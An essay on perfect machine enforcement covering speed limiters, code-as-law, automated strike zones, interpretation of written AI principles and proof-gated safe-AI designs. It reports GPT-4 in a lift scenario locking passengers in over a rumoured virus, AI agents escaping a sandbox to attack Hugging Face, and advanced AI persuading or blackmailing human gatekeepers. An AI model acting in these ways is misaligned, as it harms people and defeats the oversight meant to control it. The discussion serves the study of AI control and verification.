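# Perfect machine enforcement and the loss of discretion, equity and disobedience

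## What it means for a machine to enforce a rule perfectly

Perfect enforcement of a rule means that either nobody can break it or every breach is detected and penalized. No legal system has worked like this. Police officers miss a great deal of speeding, prosecutors drop cases, and judges accept excuses. Some of these gaps in enforcement come from a shortage of money and people. The rest come from discretion, an official's power to choose whether and how to apply a rule.

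Since the late 1990s, legal scholars have asked what changes when software and hardware take over this work. Some welcome the change. Calo, in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, lists several who want more enforcement by design because they think it discriminates less or works better. Others suspect that some of the slack in enforcement was useful. In this debate, "perfect" describes only how thoroughly a rule is enforced, not whether the rule is a good one.

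### One speed limit, enforced in three ways

Suppose a street has a speed limit of 25 miles an hour. The oldest way to enforce the limit is for people to punish drivers after they break it. A driver chooses to go 35, and an officer who happens to be there measures the speed and stops the car. The officer can write a ticket or give a warning, a prosecutor can reduce or drop the charge, and a judge decides whether the evidence is good enough, whether an excuse holds and how heavy the penalty should be. Any of these officials can let the driver off, for good reasons or bad ones.

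A speed camera automates detection and often most of the penalty. The Washington State Legislature defines an automated traffic safety camera as a vehicle sensor that works with, for example, a speed measuring device, plus a synchronised camera that takes photographs automatically. Drivers can still choose to speed, but they no longer talk to an officer at the roadside. Discretion moves to the officials who decide beforehand, for all drivers and without meeting them, where the cameras stand and how far over the limit a car must be to trigger one. Drivers can still go to court. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, is wary of most automated enforcement but fairly relaxed about cameras at traffic lights, because accused drivers can still defend themselves in court and because a camera gives nobody special treatment for race, wealth or gender.

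The third way is to prevent the offence. An intelligent speed assistance device uses satellite positioning to find the posted limit and then keeps the car from exceeding it. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* (2026) describes a demonstration in Arlington in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, an alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. The alcohol interlock is an older device of this kind. Gavaghan's *Lex Machina* (2017) describes it as a breath tester wired into the ignition that stops the car from starting if the reading is above a pre-set level.

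With a speed limiter, nearly everyone who could intervene has finished their work before the journey begins. Since July 2026, judges in Virginia have been able to order the device for drivers guilty of extreme speeding, typically for six months, according to Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?*. The judge considers the driver once, and nobody reviews individual moments of acceleration during those six months unless lawmakers have provided an override, a built-in way for an authorised person to suspend the rule.

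Lawmakers differ on how easily drivers should be able to override a speed limiter. Route Fifty's *Washington to rein in fast drivers with speed limiters* (2025) reports that Washington State's law allows three overrides a month. The bill's sponsor told Fortune that people who choose to speed with the limiter on "can't", which slightly overstates what her bill does. European Union rules for new cars are much softer. Drivers must be able to override every system, and ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* explains that with the most effective type they need only press the accelerator further. The same technology can therefore make speeding practically impossible, limit how often drivers can do it, or just make it take slightly more effort.

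The three ways of enforcing the limit can also work together. Under a New York law, sixteen speed-camera violations in a year can lead to an order to install a limiter, according to The Blaze's *The latest 'solution' to reckless driving could limit freedom* (2026), an opinion piece against the law. It objects that the device acts before the driver can make a decision, which is accurate, though supporters would say that is its purpose. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance in Washington* (2026), from an American road-safety institute, recommends limiters for drivers whose behaviour repeated punishment has not reliably changed. Drivers with limiters are still subject to ordinary traffic law. The Washington State Legislature provides that the duty to use a limiter is no defence to a traffic violation, so if the device fails and the car does 40, an officer can still cite the driver.

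### Lessig's claim that code regulates as law does

This debate's slogan, "code is law", comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998) names four things that constrain people: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the physical world as people find it, including walls and stairs. The internet's architecture is its software and hardware, which he calls code.

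Different constraints can reduce the same behavior. *Code v2* (Lessig, 2006) uses the theft of car radios as an example. A legislature could raise the penalty to life in prison, or manufacturers could make each radio work in only one car, so that a stolen radio is worthless. Both would cut theft, but a penalty comes after the act, so a thief can still decide to risk it, whereas the locked radio won't play in another car however much risk the thief accepts.

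Lessig's clearest example of code replacing a legal rule comes from Second Life, an online world in which users own plots of virtual land. Landowners could shut other users out of the first 15 metres of air above a plot, but anyone could fly above that height. American property law contains a similar compromise for aircraft, but a pilot can fly too low and face a penalty. In Second Life, nobody could break the 15-metre rule. Lessig writes that users had no more choice about obeying it than they have about gravity. But programmers wrote the rule and could have written a different one.

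"Code is law" is therefore a claim about effects. Lessig worries that programmers shape conduct as a legislature does, though they lack its authority and escape the scrutiny it faces. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) argues that people will choose the values in the code whatever happens, and that the open question is whether citizens share in the choice or leave it to the coders. He wanted constitutional values to limit what markets build as well as what Congress enacts. Readers who trust governments less than he does have resisted this proposal more than his description of how code shapes conduct.

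Most architecture constrains people much less completely than gravity does. A speed bump, one of Lessig's own examples, makes speeding unpleasant but not impossible. It also works the same way whoever is driving. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* notes that speed bumps enforce a limit but cause deaths if they delay ambulances.

### Zittrain and the devices that makers control from afar

Lessig wrote mostly about places online, and Zittrain extended the worry to things people own. He calls a device a tethered appliance if its maker can change it remotely after the sale but its owner cannot easily change it. In 2008 that meant phones, games consoles and TiVo video recorders.

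Zittrain's leading case is a patent suit. A Texas jury found that EchoStar, a satellite television company, had infringed TiVo's patents, and in August 2006 the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the millions of infringing boxes in customers' homes. Enforcing such an order against ordinary goods would have required house-to-house raids, but EchoStar only had to load an update onto its server. An appeal put the order on hold, and no recorder had been disabled when Zittrain wrote, so the case shows what a court was willing to order but not how customers would have reacted. Gavaghan describes how Amazon did use such a power a year after Zittrain's book, when it deleted several e-books from customers' Kindles during a dispute over publication rights. Amazon later apologised.

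Zittrain distinguishes three ways a maker, or a government pressuring one, can use such a device. In preemption, the maker designs the device so that the conduct is impossible from the start. In specific injunction, the maker alters devices after a court has ruled, either for all users or for just one. In surveillance, the device reports on its owner. Specific injunction is a hybrid, since a human judge makes the decision but the machine then enforces it in a way the user cannot disobey.

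Zittrain has several reasons for fearing perfect enforcement. He sets aside the most obvious one, that many of the laws are bad, because it persuades only people who already dislike them. One of his other reasons is that if a court can control a device in a country with independent judges, an authoritarian government can control the same device without them. Another is that thorough enforcement also applies mistakes thoroughly. A service sponsored by the US government helped Iranians get round their own government's censorship, but it also tried to screen out pornography. It blocked every address with "ass" in the domain name, including usembassy.state.gov. Such a mistake matters less when there are other ways to reach the site. In Zittrain's more serious example, every copy of *Ulysses* would have disappeared when the authorities banned it, and later readers would have had no book to reconsider.

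He also points out that large-scale enforcement used to need many people, any of whom might refuse an order, drag their feet or talk to a journalist. A smoking ban that each bar owner has to apply, for example, depends on more people than one that runs on smoke detectors wired to a central office. Prevention can even take a choice away from the people it protects, since a copyright owner may be happy to allow some copying. His last reason comes from the law professor Meir Dan-Cohen, who observed that the law can threaten the public with a tough penalty while quietly leaving judges room for mercy. Judges lose that discretion when a machine applies the published rule to the letter.

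Zittrain's evidence for these fears is a few incidents and many hypotheticals, with no measurements. The point about people who might refuse is probably the strongest, because it holds even if the machine never makes an error.

He thinks perfect enforcement is sometimes justified. He sees little reason to hesitate if killing could be made impossible, and complete deletion seems right to him for leaked medical records, images of child abuse and designs for nuclear weapons. He also sees how remote recall could make courts more lenient, because a judge who can recall material later has less reason to block it at the start. His rule of thumb is to disfavour perfect prevention where ordinary policing finds enough of a harm and penalties after the fact deal with it well enough. Supporters of speed limiters would answer that those penalties have already failed for drivers who keep going at 100 miles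 an hour after fines and suspensions.

### How far short of perfect the machines fall

None of these devices is strictly perfect. Zittrain notes that traffic cameras report false positives, and a limiter with an out-of-date map will hold a car to the wrong speed limit. People also find ways around them. In 2007 the film industry and technology companies introduced a new copy protection scheme for high-definition discs, and instructions for disabling it soon circulated. Lessig acknowledged from the start that hackers might choose whether to obey code. Washington's statute also lets a driver under an order to use a limiter drive an employer's vehicle for work without a limiter.

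These failures do not remove the worry, because misfires and escapes affect different people. Those with the skill to defeat a lock escape the rule, while everyone else is subject to it and to its errors. As Zittrain says, most people slow down for a speed bump instead of inventing a way around it. A system that some people can evade may therefore still enforce a rule almost perfectly against nearly everyone subject to it.

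### The functions at risk, and the question of legitimacy

Critics of perfect enforcement say that it removes things which human enforcement supplies, often without anyone having planned them:

- Interpretation: someone has to decide whether a limit that applies "when children are present" covers a street where the children are all indoors.
- Exception: an officer can disregard a 25 mph sign that a road crew forgot to take down when it finished work.
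- Leniency: an officer can let a driver off with a warning although the rule was sensible and the driver had no excuse.
- Emergency breach: a driver can speed to hospital with a bleeding passenger and explain afterwards.
- Disobedience: people can openly break an unjust law in order to change it, but not if, in Calo's example, Rosa Parks can never get to the front of the bus.
- Appeal: a driver with a ticket can ask someone with the power to cancel it, whereas a driver whose car simply would not go faster has no charge to contest.

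Automation does not necessarily remove discretion, equity and disobedience together. A speed camera removes a police officer's chance to let a driver off at the roadside, but the driver can still speed to the hospital, or in protest, and argue the case in court. A strict speed limiter prevents drivers from speeding to the hospital unless they can override it.

Whether these losses make a rule less legitimate is a separate question. Legitimacy here means the right of a rule-maker or enforcer to rule, while acceptance means that people go along with the rule. A rule can have one without the other. Gavaghan describes public benches with armrests that stop homeless people from lying down. Most passers-by never notice, so almost everyone accepts the benches, although it is doubtful that the public ever agreed to the rule they impose. A speed limit passed by an elected legislature can be unpopular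 but still legitimate. Machines also make acceptance harder to judge, because if no car can exceed the limit, we cannot infer what drivers think of it from their compliance. Zittrain argues that a rule gains legitimacy partly because people choose to help enforce it, or at least not to stand in its way. If he is right, a machine that needs nobody's help removes one source of legitimacy, however sensible the rule.

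Some researchers propose provably safe AI, in which an advanced system acts only after a checking program has accepted a proof that the act meets a safety specification, a formal statement of the behaviour or outcomes that people will allow. The appeal, as with the limiter, is that a forbidden act does not happen and nobody has to catch it. But a limiter only compares one number with another, while people writing a specification of harm would have to anticipate a vast range of situations they have never seen. Where they got it wrong, the system would apply the mistake, with no officer to notice that the case was unusual. Objections about human choice may matter less because the rule would bind a machine rather than a person, but people who needed an act that the checker blocked would still suffer the consequences.

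## How a written rule is turned into code

Programmers can turn the same speed limit into code in very different ways. It looks like the easiest kind of rule to automate, because a computer only has to compare two numbers. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would read the record of one hour-long car journey and issue mock speeding tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a Practical Ethics commentary on the experiment.

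Every program used the same journey and speed limits, but the results differed because the programmers filled gaps in the law differently. Anyone who turns a written rule into code has to decide what its terms mean, what to measure, where to set the threshold, how much leeway to allow, and what the machine should do in cases nobody foresaw. Each decision makes law, in the sense that deciding differently would change who is punished or blocked.

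### What counts as one offence

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks, speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and a set of speed limits the researchers had compiled by hand. One group was told to implement "the letter of the law". Another worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

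Students who coded the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets for a single trip than a police officer would. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) later put the possible total for that trip at more than 500. The police posted at most two cars on the same route on a given day, and often none.

Totals that high depend on how the programmer defines an offence. A speeding law forbids driving above the limit but may not specify how long one act of speeding lasts. Police officers didn't need to decide this, because an officer measures a car's speed once and stops it. The Prius took readings continuously, so the students had to choose whether to count each reading above the limit as a separate offence or an unbroken run of them as one. If a car takes one reading a second and the driver stays above the limit for eight minutes,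 the first definition gives 480 tickets and the second gives one. At $40 a ticket, the programmer's choice determines whether the driver owes $19,200 or $40.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes another choice the programmers faced. They could follow the letter of the law and punish every violation, or follow its intent and tolerate minor ones. The letter does not define an offence, and a programmer who follows the intent has to guess how much speeding the legislature was willing to ignore. A strict program would also fine a driver who had done about as much as possible to comply, because hills pushed the car over the limit even when the cruise control was set exactly at it.

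When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would accept it if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

These were students with no legal training, so their results probably varied more than a transport department's would. But a department would face the same questions, and it would give one answer instead of 52, so drivers would never see how else the rule could have been coded.

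### Measurements and thresholds

Baseball has been a much longer test of the same kind. When a batter does not swing, the umpire has to decide whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate. If it did, the pitch counts as a strike against the batter. The rulebook sets the height of the box by the batter's body as he stands ready to hit. The top is midway between his shoulders and the top of his uniform trousers, and the bottom is just below the kneecap.

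Major League Baseball began testing an automated system for calling balls and strikes in 2019. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) followed its development in *Inside Baseball* using documents, visits to games and interviews with seven league executives and eleven fans. They found that after seven years of trials, the system enforces a strike zone that differs in height, shape and position from the one in the rulebook.

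The league tried to set the height of the strike zone from the batter's stance, but the camera tracking system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, and the data were unreliable. So the league used the batter's standing height instead. This changed the rule as well as the method, because crouching makes the zone smaller under the rulebook but not under the system.

The league set the top of the strike zone at 53.5% of the batter's standing height and the bottom at 27%, after trying tops between 51% and 56%. The 53.5% figure doesn't follow from the idea of a hittable ball. League officials watched how each setting affected the game, because fans wanted to see more balls hit into play. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks, and the final setting brought strikeouts down slightly.

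The designers of baseball's automated strike zone changed its shape to match umpires' established practice, even though that practice contradicted the clear text of the rulebook. In 2019 the system used the rulebook's three-dimensional box. A steeply falling curveball that clips a corner of that box is a strike under the written rule, but umpires typically call it a ball. Players complained about the machine's calls, and umpires warned the league that nobody would believe them. The league replaced the box with a flat upright plane and later moved the plane from the front of home plate to the middle, so that fewer such pitches would count as strikes.

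The league also had to decide how much to automate. Under full automation, the system calls every pitch. Under the challenge format, a human umpire calls every pitch, and a team can appeal to the system until it has lost two challenges. In Triple-A, the level just below the major leagues, teams made an average of 3.9 challenges a game in 2024, on roughly 1% of pitches. In a league survey that year, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% wanted umpires to make every call and 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%. Most of the people surveyed were willing to let a machine decide disputed calls, but few wanted it to make every call. One reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that players and fans value the skill of catchers who make a borderline pitch look like a strike, and full automation would make that skill worthless. The league chose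 challenges for the 2026 regular season.

Traffic cameras also enforce thresholds that differ from the posted rule. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. In the District of Columbia, speed cameras issue a ticket only when a car is more than 11 mph over the limit, according to *Data Enforced* (2021), a study of their effects. On one 50 mph road, drivers can therefore go up to 61 mph without getting a ticket. A year after the camera was installed, 99% of drivers there were at or below that speed, but the average was 50 mph. The average would probably have been higher if drivers had treated 61 mph as the real limit, so perhaps many of them did not know about the tolerance.

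Wang and colleagues conclude that we should see enforcement technology as the rule itself rather than an approximation of it. This fairly describes what a pitcher or a driver faces, but it goes too far as a general account, because we could then never say that a machine had got a rule wrong. Australia's Robodebt system charged people with welfare debts they did not owe, and we can say that only if the law is separate from the software. Baseball is also a favourable case for this view, because the league that tuned the system has authority over the game, while a company that sells cameras to a city has no authority over its traffic law. Robohub reports that this is why Hartzog and Conti warned against leaving the coding of law to outside firms.

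People who build legal software have two standard remedies for bad translations: automating only clear rules and putting a lawyer on the team. The first is limited because it is hard to find rules much clearer than a speed limit or the strike zone. Escher, Bilik and colleagues tested the second in *Code-ifying the Law* (2024) by asking fifteen teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy statute into a tool that would tell ordinary users how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the teams with a law student mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. Six mixed teams of students are too few to show that lawyers never help. But if people who have just read the statute closely miss their tool's errors, a user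 has little chance of noticing them.

### Cases nobody foresaw

A careful enough drafter could in principle have answered every question raised so far in advance, but the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that no drafter can answer every possible question. He called the reason open texture. We use the word "cat" without difficulty, but if a creature looked like a cat and then grew to an enormous size, or came back to life after it died, we would not know whether to call it one. Nobody has ever needed to decide. We could add a clause about giant cats, but there would still be other cases we had not foreseen.

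H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, brought the idea into law with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot settle everything beforehand. They do not know what combinations of facts will arise, and because of this their own aims are partly unsettled. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park and were thinking of cars. They had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When such a child turns up, someone has to weigh the two, and Hart thought that this person makes a fresh choice rather than finding an answer already in the rule.

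Open texture is different from vagueness, although Hart's examples include both. "Vehicle" is vague if people who know all about mobility scooters still disagree over whether the word covers them. The park authority can remove this vagueness by adding a line about mobility scooters. But when Hart first used the example in 1958, nobody disagreed about delivery robots, because nobody had seen one. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, and thought more exact rules could remove vagueness but not open texture.

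Plain drafting errors are simpler. If the authority meant to ban vehicles after dusk and the notice says "before dusk", the drafters knew the right answer but failed to write it down. A clear rule can also cover a case it should not, such as an ambulance, but that is a problem with the rule's scope rather than doubt about its meaning.

Software handles unforeseen cases differently from a person. A park keeper who meets a delivery robot for the first time can stop to think or ring the council. Suppose the council replaces the keeper with an automatic gate that excludes vehicles, and a programmer defines a vehicle as anything on wheels that weighs more than 20 kilograms. The gate would stop a 30-kilogram wheeled robot but admit a 15-kilogram one, as well as a legged robot of any weight, even though nobody decided to allow legged robots. This happens because the definition sorts everything into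 two groups, including things the programmer never imagined. If she adds a third group for "unknown", she still has to choose whether the gate opens for it.

Measurements can fail in the same way. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow but records that it stopped, because its wheels were no longer turning. The programmer used stationary wheels as the test for a stopped car, which works on a dry road but can fail on snow.

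### An "authorised system" behind a proof gate

People who write a safety specification for an AI system must follow the same steps. For example, a hospital might use an AI agent for paperwork. Each message the agent sends must first pass a proof gate, where a checking program called a verifier has to accept a proof. One of the hospital's rules is that the agent may send patient records only to authorised systems.

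A verifier cannot test "authorised system" as it stands, so an engineer has to replace it with something a program can test. A natural choice is a list *L* of cryptographic keys, one for each outside service that the hospital has approved. For any act *a* that sends a record, the rule becomes:

$$\text{allow}(a) \iff \text{key}(\text{recipient}(a)) \in L$$

The gate releases the record if and only if the recipient's key is on the list. This rule is precise, and a verifier can check it every time.

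One of the approved services transcribes doctors' dictation. When the hospital approves it, it is a single program running on the vendor's own computers. A year later, the vendor replaces it with an AI agent that handles most recordings itself but subcontracts the difficult passages to agents at other companies and sends them parts of the patient's record. The vendor's key stays the same, so the hospital's agent can still give a valid proof that the key is on the list, even though patient records now reach companies the hospital has never heard of.

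The engineer wrote down what everyone meant at the time, so it is hard to call this a drafting error. "Authorised system" was clear enough that anybody at the hospital could have said which services were on the list, but nobody had asked whether a service that hires others for each job is one system or many.

The hospital now has three options. It can treat whoever holds the key as the authorised system, which allows the transfers but reduces patients' privacy. It can require every machine that touches a record to have a key on the list. The verifier would then need facts about the vendor's subcontractors that it cannot observe, and without them the gate would block every transcript, including one for a patient due for surgery in the morning. Or the hospital can accept a signed statement from the vendor about whom it hires, in which case "authorised" would mean "vouched for by the vendor".

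Each option trades privacy against care, and a hospital would normally want its managers or lawyers to make that trade. Until someone notices, the formula determines it instead. The proof doesn't help anyone notice, because it shows only that the act fits the formula, which may no longer match the meaning of the word.

### Rules for AI in ordinary language

Many rules for AI systems remain ordinary sentences and are never turned into formulas. Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, uses written principles such as an instruction to choose the response that is less risky for humanity in the long run. A model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and a model also judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Training then makes the system more likely to give answers like the revised and preferred ones.

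*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that somebody or something still has to interpret these sentences. A model told to minimise harm might count only physical injury, or it might also count hurt feelings and damaged reputations, and it might switch between the two readings without warning.

Researchers rewrote 56 principles from the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude as plain duties. They then asked five openly available language models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each duty. For 20 of the 56 duties, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85% for two duties, one requiring the response to recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment and the other requiring it to indicate a desire solely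 for humanity's benefit.

He and colleagues measure the amount of disagreement with entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of answers is:

$$D_C(s) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log P(y)$$

Here *C* is the set of rules, *s* is the conversation, and *P(y)* is the share of judges who answer *y*. If all five judges agree, the entropy is zero. With logarithms to base 2, a split of four to one gives about 0.72 and a split of three to two gives about 0.97.

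He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations, and told all the judges to read the rules in the same way. They tried twelve ways of reading, adapted from those lawyers use for statutes, including a narrow reading that stays close to the text and a broad one that looks to its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no such instruction. But the instructions did not always help, and for the rule about humanity's benefit only a few did. They also report that rewriting ambiguous rules made judgements more consistent.

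The headline figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Most of Claude's original principles are for choosing the better of two answers, which is easier than applying an absolute duty. If a user wants help with a spreadsheet, it is unclear whether a good answer "recognises universal equality" or whether the rule applies at all. Agreement also doesn't show that a verdict is right, since five judges who follow the same bad instruction will all agree. Still, all five models received the same rules and conversations, so in many cases the verdict depended on which model was judging.

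### Letting a language model interpret the rule

One reply to the problem of the park gate is to use a language model, which doesn't need a definition of "vehicle" with a weight in it. The model can interpret the rule in light of its purpose, apply it to the delivery robot and give a sensible answer. This restores something important, because the model assesses the unforeseen case when it arises, with its facts available, whereas the programmer had to guess years earlier.

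He and colleagues illustrate both the benefit and the risk. They told GPT-4 that it was a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a government order to stay indoors. When a couple then got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. Later, when the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out because it judged that keeping them there now risked more harm than good. A fixed definition of "harm" would not have led it to reconsider. But it had also imprisoned two people because of a rumour, under a rule that most readers would take to forbid doing so.

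One result is that the rule becomes less predictable. Engineers can freeze a model and make it give the same output for the same input, but that only makes it repeatable. A rule is predictable if the people under it can read it and tell beforehand what will happen to them, and the couple in the lift could not have done so. Wang et al. add that when a generative model enforces a rule, the rule that people experience becomes probabilistic too. Newer models are much more capable than the five judges in the 2025 experiment and may well agree more often. If Hart is right, though, greater skill will not remove all disagreement, because an open case requires a choice between competing interests, and competent judges choose differently. Courts limit this disagreement through precedent and appeals. He et al. find no comparable safeguards in the way developers train models on written principles.

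Using a language model also limits what can be proved. Suppose the hospital replaces its list of keys with a language model that classifies each recipient as an authorised system or not. The verifier can then prove only that the model classified a recipient as authorised. Proving that the classification was correct would require a formal definition of "authorised system", which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

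The hospital could use both checks, sending a message only if the key is on the list and the model does not object. The guarantee would survive, because every message sent would still satisfy the formula. The model might detect the dictation service's subcontractors, hold the record back and refer it to a member of staff. But the model can only add refusals. If the hospital has to move its patients to a clinic that is not on the list, the gate will block their records even if the model correctly judges that the clinic should have them. To send them, someone would need the power to override the formula.

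## How a proof check decides what an AI system may do

The hospital's list of approved keys is about the simplest rule a proof gate could enforce, because the verifier only has to look up a key. But researchers who propose proof gates for advanced AI want a verifier to check what an act will do in the world before the AI system can carry it out.

Kang and Kim (2026) argue for requiring a proof mainly because testing cannot rule out a failure nobody has found. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* discusses an incident from July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. Unlike any number of passed tests, a proof can show that there is no way out, at least for a mathematical description of the environment.

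### World model, specification and verifier

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings that predicts the outcome of each action the system might take. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system, or a single output from it, meets the specification according to the world model.

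The design needs a world model because a rule such as "do not injure anyone" is about outcomes. A command to a robot's motors is only a few numbers, and a verifier cannot determine from those numbers alone whether someone is standing in the way.

The AI system that produces an output can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee comes from the check. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set that limit by collective deliberation.

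"Safe" in this framework always means safe relative to the world model. If the model is wrong, a flawless proof can approve a harmful act. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The probability that the system really meets the specification is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

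If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of no errors is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. The recommended safeguards are therefore a monitor that compares the model with what is actually happening and a simpler backup system that takes over if the two disagree. Switching the AI off may not be enough, because a self-driving car, for example, still needs a controller while it is moving.

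### One proposed act at the gate

In an invented example, a delivery robot in a hospital corridor plans one second of movement at a time. The safety specification requires it to stop before anyone can touch it. In the world model, the robot brakes at *a* = 1 metre per second squared, and anyone nearby may walk in any direction at up to *u* = 2 metres per second.

A nurse is standing 6 metres ahead. The robot's planning software, which could be a large neural network, proposes to drive towards her for one second at *v* = 1.5 metres per second. It has to attach a certificate showing that the robot could still stop in time. During that second and the braking that follows, the robot moves forward and the nurse might walk towards it, so the distance it needs is

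$$d(v) = v + \frac{v^2}{2a} + u\left(1 + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

At 1.5 metres per second this comes to about 7.6 metres. The nurse is only 6 metres away, so no valid certificate exists and the gate rejects the plan. The planner submits a new plan at 1 metre per second, which needs 5.5 metres. The verifier checks the arithmetic and accepts, and the robot drives for one second before it has to submit another plan.

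The nurse was standing still, reading a chart. At the higher speed the robot would have stopped within 2.7 metres, so the plan was safe. The gate refused it because, under the model, the nurse could have walked straight at the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in this way. Nobody has a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect, so the designer lists everything a person might do and requires the proof to hold for all of it. As a result, the robot in the corridor model cannot move at any speed towards anyone within 2 metres of it.

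The same model leaves too little safety margin for children. A child running at 4 metres per second covers 8 metres in the two seconds that the slower plan takes, and could hit the robot while it is still moving, even if the verifier made no mistake.

### From proof-carrying code to machines that demand proofs

Computer scientists worked out the basic arrangement for ordinary software in the 1990s. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, by Necula and Lee, describes how a kernel, the core of an operating system, can run programs from strangers. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. Necula and Lee called such a program proof-carrying code. The kernel checks the proof before running the program. This requires no trust in the supplier and no approval from anyone else, and the kernel does not have to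 monitor the program once the proof has passed.

This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Necula and Lee say that generating proofs is the main practical difficulty, so the design leaves that job to the supplier. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, cite a 300-line program that can check proofs in all of mainstream mathematics. They expect AI to take over the search for proofs. Their plan allows an AI system to write both the program and its proof, but not the proof checker.

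Tegmark and Omohundro also want to extend the method from programs to physical machines. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before a device performs it. Computer chips would run only certified programs, and drones would not fly or DNA synthesisers operate without a proof of safety. The hardware would make violations physically impossible, so enforcement would not involve courts or fines.

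Tegmark and Omohundro want to take people out of these decisions because an advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them into agreeing to a bad request. Zittrain valued the people in a chain of enforcement because any of them might refuse a bad order. People can do either, and which matters more probably depends on the act. A guard who can be talked into making an exception is a serious weakness when the act is launching a nuclear weapon, one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples.

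Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme, in which society agrees on safety standards and machines enforce them, to drug approval. But experts at a drug regulator weigh evidence and can ask for more, whereas a proof checker only accepts or rejects. The scheme allows the rules to change through "meta-contracts", which could, for example, define a voting procedure for updating a contract. A vote could improve the rule for later cases, but would usually come too late for someone whose act the hardware has just blocked.

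### Why a sound gate refuses safe acts

A gate is sound if it never allows an act that, according to the world model, would break the specification. The easiest way to make a gate sound is to make it cautious. One way to do that is to use a model that overstates possible harm, as with the corridor robot. Another is to write a specification stricter than safety requires. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an example, the requirement that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. A system that met this requirement might well be safe, but it would also rule out many useful systems that would be safe.

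The gate also refuses any act that has not been proved safe. A proof may be missing because the act is harmful, because the model is too conservative, or because the act is safe in the model but the software ran out of time before it found the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro defend this policy with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so they argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. This is a good reason to distrust a system for which no proof exists, but a weaker reason to refuse an act because nobody has found a proof in time. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in 2<sup>*m*</sup> states, so a proof may exist but be far too hard to find.

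### The program that solves a puzzle and then opens a safe

Better software would reduce these refusals but could not eliminate them for every possible program. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may read the code and take any amount of time to analyze it. The rule is that no program may ever open the safe. A rulebook is checkable if every approval is based on a certificate that a machine can check in a finite time.

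If *B(p, t)* means that program *p* opens the safe within *t* steps, then

$$p \text{ is safe} \iff \text{for every } t,\ \text{not } B(p,t)$$

Anyone can confirm a violation by running the program until the safe opens. But if the safe is still closed after a thousand steps, it could still open at step 1,001.

The proof uses a program that works on a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds a solution. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Suppose a checkable rulebook admitted every safe program and no unsafe one. For any puzzle, we could write the matching program, then search at the same time for a solution and for a certificate that the program is safe. We would eventually find a solution if there was one, and otherwise we would find the certificate, which would show that the search for a solution never ends. This would give us a method for deciding whether any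 given computation will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such method can exist, so the rulebook can't exist either.

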